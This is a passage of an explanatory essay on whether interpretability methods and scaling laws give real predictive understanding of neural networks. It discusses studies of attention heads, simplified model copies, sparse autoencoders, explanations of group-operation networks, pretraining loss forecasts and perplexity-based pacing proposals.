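Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the weight decay, the random starting values and a few other settings. All of them correctly classified at least 99 per cent of new strings of the familiar kinds, but their answers differed widely on strings like the last one in the table. Sixty-six networks output yes every time, as the counting rule requires. Many of the deeper ones tended to follow the nesting rule, although only three followed it perfectly. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, output yes whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have given many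 wrong answers, so no ordinary test would have revealed it.

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much information each position takes from the others. At the end of the string, a head spreads its weight over all the brackets. Some heads clearly separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, such as the third bracket in the last row of the table, from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings with both kinds of position.

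A network that only compares totals does not obviously need to track where the nesting fails, so the researchers expected networks with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. They counted a network as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head met this criterion. However, only 68 per cent of the networks that followed the rule had the head, so the method missed the rest.

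Knowing how the networks were trained was often more useful than looking inside them. Li and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked networks that follow the nesting rule above those that don't, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, while a formula using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95. But the formula scored only 0.54 on combinations of depth and weight decay that they had not used to fit it, while the head still scored 0.73. So the head was more useful when nobody had tried a similar network before, which is when people most need help.

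The other task was turning English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules. A network could move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, turning "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", or it could move whichever auxiliary came first, producing "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that differed essentially only in their random choices, so nobody could predict a model's rule from its training settings. For this task, they looked for an attention head that gave the main verb's auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just before the question began.

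Of the 79 models, 59 had this head, and 76 per cent of those followed the grammatical rule. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85 per cent had the head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. That is a real difference, but someone who predicted the grammatical rule for every model, without checking for the head, would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

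### A sign that works against what it predicts

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket networks caused the behaviour they predicted. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. If the hierarchical heads were carrying out the nesting rule, the networks should have followed it less often after this change.

This happened for one type of head, which always gives more attention to the positions where nesting fails. But most of the networks with hierarchical heads had another type, whose attention depends on the end of the string. If closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the last bracket, the head attends to the positions where nesting fails, and otherwise it attends to the rest. This second type was as good a sign of the nesting rule as the first, but it interfered with the rule. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns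 from networks with this type of head, the networks followed the rule more often.

Something can be a sign of an outcome and still work against it. Fire engines outside a building are a good sign that it is on fire, but sending them away would make the fire worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Some evidence supports the second idea, since on unfamiliar strings a quarter of these heads switched to favouring the positions where nesting fails.

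Woodward holds that an explanation must let us work out what would happen if someone intervened. A person who relied on these heads could predict the networks' answers to new strings very well and still expect the opposite of what happens when the heads are removed. Success at predicting responses to new inputs is therefore not good evidence of success at predicting responses to interventions, or vice versa.

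But Li and colleagues had a reason to expect the connection, so the heads weren't a mere coincidence in the data. They were right about which rule the networks followed, and would have been wrong only if they had claimed that these heads carried it out. In Marr's terms, they aimed to identify the task and the algorithm, not the machinery.

The reversal also does not happen in every case. In the question task, removing the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues call the bracket result a "proof of existence", and they cite other work in which features that caused a model's behaviour predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did.

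Li and colleagues also found that removing the attention patterns barely affected accuracy on familiar strings, which fell by 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly related across networks, so an intervention's effect on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that a network's backup parts, which can hide the effect of removing another part, may work on familiar inputs but fail on others.

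### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

Li predicted a single fact about each network, the rule it would follow. Predicting individual answers is harder. Researchers often simplify a network until they can understand it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal activity varies most. If the simplified copy gives the same answers as the original, it seems reasonable to study the copy instead.

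Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified copies of a network still match it on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A network can do this by computing each position's nesting depth, then finding the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

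The copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, even with only four dimensions left in the numbers that direct the second layer's attention. On new patterns, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Friedman and colleagues found that the copies had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions. Confusing depth 4 with depth 6 presumably does little harm in strings that rarely have unmatched brackets at both. Someone who studied the copy would have concluded that the network had learned a cruder method than it had.

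A different simplification gave the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. This copy matched the original closely even on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the copy did slightly better, so using the copy to predict the original's accuracy would have given too high a figure.

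Larger models trained to predict the next character in Java programs had a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's in cases where the original was right. The simplified models agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Agreement was not noticeably lower, however, on Java programs with deeper nesting than in training.

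One cause of the problem is that the strongest activity in a network is not always the most important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes both an easy feature of its input and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activity varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. A plot of the top two directions would not have shown that the network could compute the hard feature.

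Friedman and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have made the same mistake. Past research on the retina used images of simple bars and grids, but some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so researchers could not have discovered what those cells do from these images.

Friedman's results are compatible with Li's, because one can identify the rule a network follows without being able to reproduce its mistakes. But they show that even nearly perfect agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a simplified account will hold on unfamiliar ones. In these cases, researchers can easily check by running both the network and the copy on unfamiliar inputs before trusting the copy.

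### Scoring a description of a neuron

Many accounts of a network consist of short descriptions, such as "this neuron is active for words about fish". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading these descriptions by the predictions they support. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with a neuron's activity at each word, and writes a description. Then a model that has only the description and some text predicts how active the neuron will be at each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

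Suppose a neuron's activity over five words is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, and the model uses the description to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, a high score, even though the description missed one of the two words that activated the neuron. The missed word might show what else the neuron responds to.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6 per cent, which GPT-4 had rated as well explained. Even among these, when a description implied that a neuron would be active, it was active only 64 per cent of the time. The paper also found that intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in their descriptions.

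Bills's score was meant to measure how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the model's output. A neuron can be active for every mention of fish without influencing anything the model says about fish. Similarly, in Anthropic's later experiment, only one of the two "green" features affected the answer about the colour of grass. The score is still useful for rejecting descriptions, because one that can't predict when the neuron is active is wrong or incomplete.

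### Finding features in random networks

If an interpretability method finds meaningful parts in a network that has learned nothing, finding them in a trained network is less impressive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random parameters. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, then scored the descriptions with a related method that takes less compute than Bills's. In this method, a language model reads the description and text with certain words marked, and judges whether those words activated the feature.

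In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. For the smallest models, the random networks' scores were lower, as in an earlier experiment with one-layer networks, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The descriptions of random networks may have been true. A language model represents a word with the same list of numbers each time the word enters it, and random layers scramble this list without destroying the information in it. So a feature in a random network can respond reliably to one word, and a description that names the word will predict the feature's activity well. To test how much the scores depended on this consistency, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random list, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

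They also found a difference that the scores did not show. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied sets of words, which may mean that they represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. An accurate description of a feature therefore does not show that training produced the feature, let alone that the feature helps explain what the network can do.

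In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature stood for a fixed, random pattern of activity, so training could affect only when the feature was active. In another, training could move each pattern, but not far from its random starting point. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has found a model's real features, these versions should score much worse than ordinary ones.

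Descriptions of the partly random autoencoders' features scored 0.87 out of 1, only slightly worse than the 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When the researchers used features to make precise changes to the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. However, in the version with limited movement, training could still turn each pattern by up to 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room for learning, so its success is less surprising than that of the version with fixed patterns.

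Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a dataset while missing most of the features that generated it.

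Korznikov's results mean that high scores, including scores for successful edits, are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. They don't show that every reported feature is an illusion. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California relied on a specific change of answer, from "Austin" to "Sacramento", rather than on an average score.

### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

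The modular addition network was unusual because researchers could explain almost everything it did. When two teams tried to extend that explanation to a harder task, they studied the same kind of network but reached incompatible conclusions.

Shuffling five cards in one fixed way and then in another gives the same result as a single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Combining shuffles this way is a group operation, and modular addition is a simpler example of one.

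Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiply the two matrices. This naturally extends the explanation for modular addition, because turning through an angle is also multiplication by a matrix. To score a possible answer, a network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the simplest matrices, which contain only 0s and 1s, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they began, which is all five if the answer is right. The networks mainly used a slightly smaller version of these matrices, which lowers every score by one. For one network, scores of this kind from two types of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and removing the rest did not make the network perform worse.

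Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of working out whether a shuffle is odd or even. They found that nearly every hidden unit responded almost identically to all the shuffles in certain sets, called cosets. One coset contains every shuffle that puts card 1 in position 5. By combining many such units, a network can work out where each card goes and score a possible answer by how many placements it shares with the right one.

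Suppose the right answer leaves the cards in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, and we want to score the shuffle that leaves them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. On the matrix account, doing the right shuffle and then undoing this one leaves three cards where they began, so its score is 3. On the coset account, the two shuffles put three cards in the same positions, so its score is also 3. With the simplest matrices, the two scores are the same for every pair of shuffles, so nobody could choose between the accounts by looking at the outputs.

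Stander and colleagues therefore intervened in 128 trained networks. They had calculated that each hidden unit would work better if its output did not depend on the sign of its input, so they replaced the usual step, which turns negative numbers into zero, with one that makes them positive. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, although the networks had never trained with the new step. Several other interventions also had the effects they expected. The improvement looked like strong support for the coset account because the matrix account had not predicted it.

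Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both described individual units correctly, but that neither team had fully explained how the units work together. In their account, the units form organised sets based on a symmetrical arrangement of points. For the most common type of matrix, there are five points, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. A unit in such a set has both the property that Chughtai's team noticed and the one that Stander's team noticed.

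The new account also explained why, in the earlier results, the networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Neither of the earlier accounts had explained this. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete set needs at least 25 units for the common type and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by using each one to calculate an accuracy that a network was mathematically guaranteed to reach. Over 100 newly trained networks, the guaranteed accuracy under the coset account was 0 per cent for every network. Under the new account it averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. Many of the networks where the new account failed lacked the complete sets of units it describes, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

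Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So the coset account could have passed Stander's tests even if it was wrong. They conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. Their own method has the opposite weakness, since a guarantee of 0 per cent may only mean that the calculation was too cautious.

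Stander and colleagues tested their account against the one rival they knew about, and theirs did better. That was a good reason to prefer it to the rival, but not to think it complete. An explanation that neither team had considered eventually did better than both.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

If only two accounts of a network compete, another experiment might decide between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many competing accounts there can be. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. An earlier section showed that three units can solve the same problem. Because the network was small, a program could check every possible circuit in it.

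Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each did the whole job perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical steps such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

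One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when two switches are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count any value above 0.5 as active, the unit detects that at least one switch is on, but with a threshold of 1.5 it detects that both are on. Either interpretation can be part of a correct account of the network's answer, but they describe different algorithms.

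Some of the 45,543 explanations therefore conflict less than the total suggests. Someone who reports the unit's actual values, instead of calling it active or inactive, doesn't have to choose between "at least one" and "both". The number of circuits is a more serious problem. Each of the 85 may well be able to do the job alone, but researchers usually want to know which part does it when the whole network is intact, and this test can't show that.

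Choosing the smallest circuits also left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues think stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The test from an earlier section, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and compares the damage, would presumably reject some of the 85.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. They could not check every circuit in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers alone. These results don't show that a large language model has the same problem, though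 Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why it would disappear.

New inputs cannot help to choose between these explanations, because the two switches have only four possible settings and every explanation on the list gives the right answer for all four. For the bracket networks, however, the counting rule and the nesting rule gave different answers for strings that the networks had not seen, so one new string could be enough to reject one of the rules. A correct prediction supports an explanation more strongly when rival explanations predicted something else.

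Whether it matters that several explanations survive may depend on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues note that two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions, like the equivalent theories that Feynman valued. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use whichever explanation is most convenient. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know whether 84 other circuits could take the place of the one removed.

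### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) that studying a network's insides should be part of judging whether it is fit for use. Two models can get the same score on a standard test, one by sound reasoning and the other by a shortcut that will fail later. An account of their inner workings could reveal the difference before the shortcut fails. Lee and colleagues say that for this to work, claims about a network's insides must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

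Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. They think sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility but might meet the other two. One reason for doubt is that a feature related to refusing requests, found using chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate attention patterns worst, as failing all three standards. That seems too harsh on prediction, since Li's attention heads predicted well which rule a network would follow, though Li's networks were small and the tasks artificial.

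In their main example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor", and it chooses the masculine. In this hypothetical case, all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors. An investigator finds a neuron that causes the masculine form and is active in every sentence about a doctor. If the neuron detects doctors, the model treats doctors as men by default, but if it detects men, the neuron is not evidence of bias. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, and suppressing the neuron in those sentences would have the same effect whichever was right.

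A sentence about a female doctor would test whether a neuron simply detects doctors. If the neuron stays inactive, it does not. It might still detect men or only male doctors, and the investigator would need a sentence about a male nurse to find out which.

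## Is accurate prediction enough without an explanation?

Engineers can predict how well a large language model will perform without examining its neurons. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the much larger model's size. If accurate prediction were enough for understanding, nobody would need to know why the curve has that shape.

### Extending a curve

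A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's loss to its size, its data or the computation that went into training it. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the final loss and *C* is the amount of computation. *E* is the loss that remains however much computation is used, because nobody can guess the next word of a text every time. The number *a* is the difference between *L* and *E* for a run with one unit of computation, and *b* determines how quickly that difference shrinks as computation increases.

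For a language model, the loss measures how well it predicts the next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over many tokens gives the loss, also called log-perplexity. A token that the model gave a probability of one half counts as 0.69, and a token that it gave a probability of 1 counts as 0.

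Suppose three training runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation and end with losses of 2.8, 2.4 and 2.2. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. Under the formula, every hundredfold increase removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, and here that fraction is half. Two more increases should therefore lower the loss by 0.1 and 0.05, so a run 10,000 times larger than the biggest so far should end at 2.05. If the reductions keep halving, all those after the third run add up to 0.2, which puts the floor *E* at 2.0. The other two values are *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.15.

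Without the floor, a formula fitted to the smallest and largest runs would forecast 1.73 instead of 2.05. It would also put the middle run at 2.48 rather than 2.40, so an engineer could notice the error. Small errors in the measured losses also affect the fit. If the third loss had been 2.21, the forecast would have been 2.08 and the floor 2.04. Because three runs determine three numbers exactly, the engineer would need a fourth run to find out whether the formula fits.

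None of this requires any idea of why the loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues tried to derive the exponent from the statistics of text, but an engineer can measure it without knowing why it has that value.

### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known extrapolation of this kind. Shortly after training began, the company very accurately forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results. It based the forecast on a formula fitted to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The formula included a minimum loss that more computation could not reduce.

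OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't verify that the forecast came first. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to want a forecast before spending so much on one training run, and other companies have since relied on the same method.

The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. These predictions were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. In another task, models had to judge whether a gamble had been worth taking, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had become less accurate at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

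Exceptions like this are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at existing data on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend in only 18 of them (39 per cent). On other tasks it jumped, got worse, or followed no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely.

Part of the problem is that steady improvement on individual tokens can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct tokens in a row. If the model gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token this rises to 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 82 per cent.

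The loss is also an average over all the tokens in the text. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model that improved from very poor at sums (a loss of 5 on those tokens) to perfect would lower its average loss by only 0.0005. An engineer could therefore predict the average loss to three decimal places without knowing whether the model could add.

### Loss against computation and loss against the calendar

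In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the companies should adopt this loss as a common measure of progress. He wrote that most techniques in AI harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data.

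According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Undoing the logarithm gives typical probabilities for the correct token of 37, 40 and 45 per cent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to pretraining loss data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then about seven times as fast after February 2026, at 0.156 a year. Someone who had extended the old line over nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the new rate gives 0.117. The difference of 0.10 is more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR has since estimated the speed-up at between about four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår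 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The failed expectation was that loss would keep falling over time at its earlier pace. A scaling law relates loss to computation rather than to time, and it applies to a fixed recipe, meaning a fixed design, kind of data and training method. OpenAI's chart has dates along the bottom, and its models came from different recipes. Raschka asked for the same chart with computation in place of dates, which is needed to test a scaling law.

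The formula does show that something other than steady growth must have happened. If computation grows by the same factor every year and the recipe stays the same, each year's improvement is smaller than the last, as in the example above. More exactly, the loss falls each year at a rate of

*b* × (*L* − *E*) × *g*

where *g* is the yearly rise in the logarithm of computation. Just before and just after February 2026, *b*, *L* and *E* would have been the same on a single curve, so *g* would have had to become seven times as large. If OpenAI had been increasing the computation for pretraining fourfold each year, it would have had to start increasing it about 16,000-fold, which is absurd. But if it had been adding only half as much again each year, a 17-fold yearly increase would have been enough, and a company with unused capacity might manage that for a while.

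In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw argues that OpenAI had fallen behind after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The company then solved its problems, gw argues, and applied two years of accumulated research using the computers it had acquired in the meantime. Anthropic's record somewhat supports this. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss may also have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

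Changing the recipe can improve a model greatly without more computation. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) combined published model designs and training methods from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. By 2025, better data helped as much as using 12 times as much computation, and better designs and methods as much as using 3.7 times as much. They judged the models by their answers to fairly easy test questions, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the figures for OpenAI's models may be quite different. But each such improvement changes the curve, so engineers have to measure *E*, *a* and *b* again.

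The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI used a small amount of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the chart might be an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but mentions another possible problem, which is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before February 2026, so it could distort the early part of the chart but would not by itself produce the later bend.

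### The same loss and different abilities

Pretraining is only part of how companies make a chatbot. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article compares losses with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures:

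| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but ranked third in ability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

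Changes in the two trends have not coincided either. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that most of its measures of ability began to rise faster around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's main index nor METR's shows a matching change. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offer a possible explanation in a preliminary note. They suggest that models also differ in how well they work things out by writing a long answer, and that this skill can improve while the loss stays the same.

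So an accurate forecast of the loss would not have let anyone forecast these models' abilities. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now report that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but this is accommodation of a known result. It also expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. That is a prediction made in advance, but almost any impressive new ability would fit it. A more testable forecast would name a task that a model at 0.69 could do and a model at 0.75 could not.

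Adding a model's release date to its pretraining loss improves the prediction. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used both to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. It made little difference whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which is also evidence that OpenAI's choice of code did not distort its chart. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average.

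The formula predicts well but explains very little. It uses the release date as a proxy for whatever the companies learned about reinforcement learning and other methods over time. Like the barometer, it works only as long as nobody interferes with it. Delaying a finished model's release by two years would add nearly 14 points to its predicted score without making the model any more capable.

People may soon interfere with the loss too. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on the loss, and stay within them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour such limits as one measure among several but warn that companies could get round them. They write that it should be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter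 Z. If such a model gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Kaplan worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that if the pattern in downloadable models held for the leading companies, a limit on the loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

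So far, lower loss has accompanied greater ability often enough to be informative, but companies had no reason to separate the two. A regulator needs to know whether the connection would hold under a limit, and past correlations don't show that. Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the proposal, including that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or therefore how much further the loss can fall.

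### Predicting success one question at a time

Some researchers try to predict which questions a model will get right, rather than its average score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales. The scales measure, for example, how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires and how unusual it is. A score of 0 means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and 5 means that the demand is very high.

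Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and measured how each one's success fell as a demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. They also trained a separate program to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would answer a given question correctly. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, puts the accuracy at about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. This figure needs a baseline, because if a model is right 80 per cent of the time, always predicting success will also be right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers did compare their method with two less transparent ones that predicted success from the text of the question. Their method did better, particularly on tasks and sets of questions that were not in the training data.

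The title of their paper refers to explanation as well as prediction. Suppose a model usually copes with logical reasoning up to level 3 and fails a question at level 5. Saying that it failed because its reasoning ability is only 3 is nearly circular, because the number 3 just summarises which questions it got right before. The questions' difficulty ratings do add something, because they come from the questions and not from the model's results. They imply that the model would be more likely to succeed if the question were rewritten to need less reasoning but the same knowledge, which a researcher can test. This tells us which feature of the question caused trouble, but not what went wrong inside the network.

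METR rates tasks more simply, by how long they take a person. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without the usual assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

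Fithian's curve also better predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Looking at what the tasks have in common might explain the flat part, but someone who only wants to know whether a model will manage a 20-minute task can use the curve without that explanation.

### Ptolemy's circles

People who doubt that such regularities amount to understanding compare them with Ptolemy's second-century astronomy. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, which itself moves along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used the system for more than 1,300 years because it usually predicted the planets' positions to within a few degrees. But the planets don't orbit the Earth. A scaling law might likewise make accurate predictions for a long time without correctly explaining anything about how networks learn.

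Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, but it was wrong about the phases of Venus, which nobody could observe before the telescope. The system always kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so we should mostly see its dark side and never see it nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw a full range of phases through a telescope. Similarly, forecasts of a neural network's loss can be accurate while still being a poor guide to its particular abilities.

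Defenders of scaling laws reply that much of physics started as curve fitting. Kepler noticed in 1618 that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year lasts √(5.2³), or about 11.9, Earth years. Kepler couldn't correctly explain why the rule held. Newton derived it from his theory of gravity almost 70 years later, and he could hardly have tested the theory so well without Kepler's rule.

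Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, knew the wavelengths of four lines in the light from hydrogen. In 1885 he found that they all fitted

wavelength = 364.56 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

in nanometres, with *n* equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. For *n* = 7 the formula gives 397.0, and Balmer didn't know of any such line. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already measured it. By Douglas's definition this was a prediction, because the person making it did not know the answer. Nobody could explain the formula until Niels Bohr did in 1913, with a new theory of the atom.

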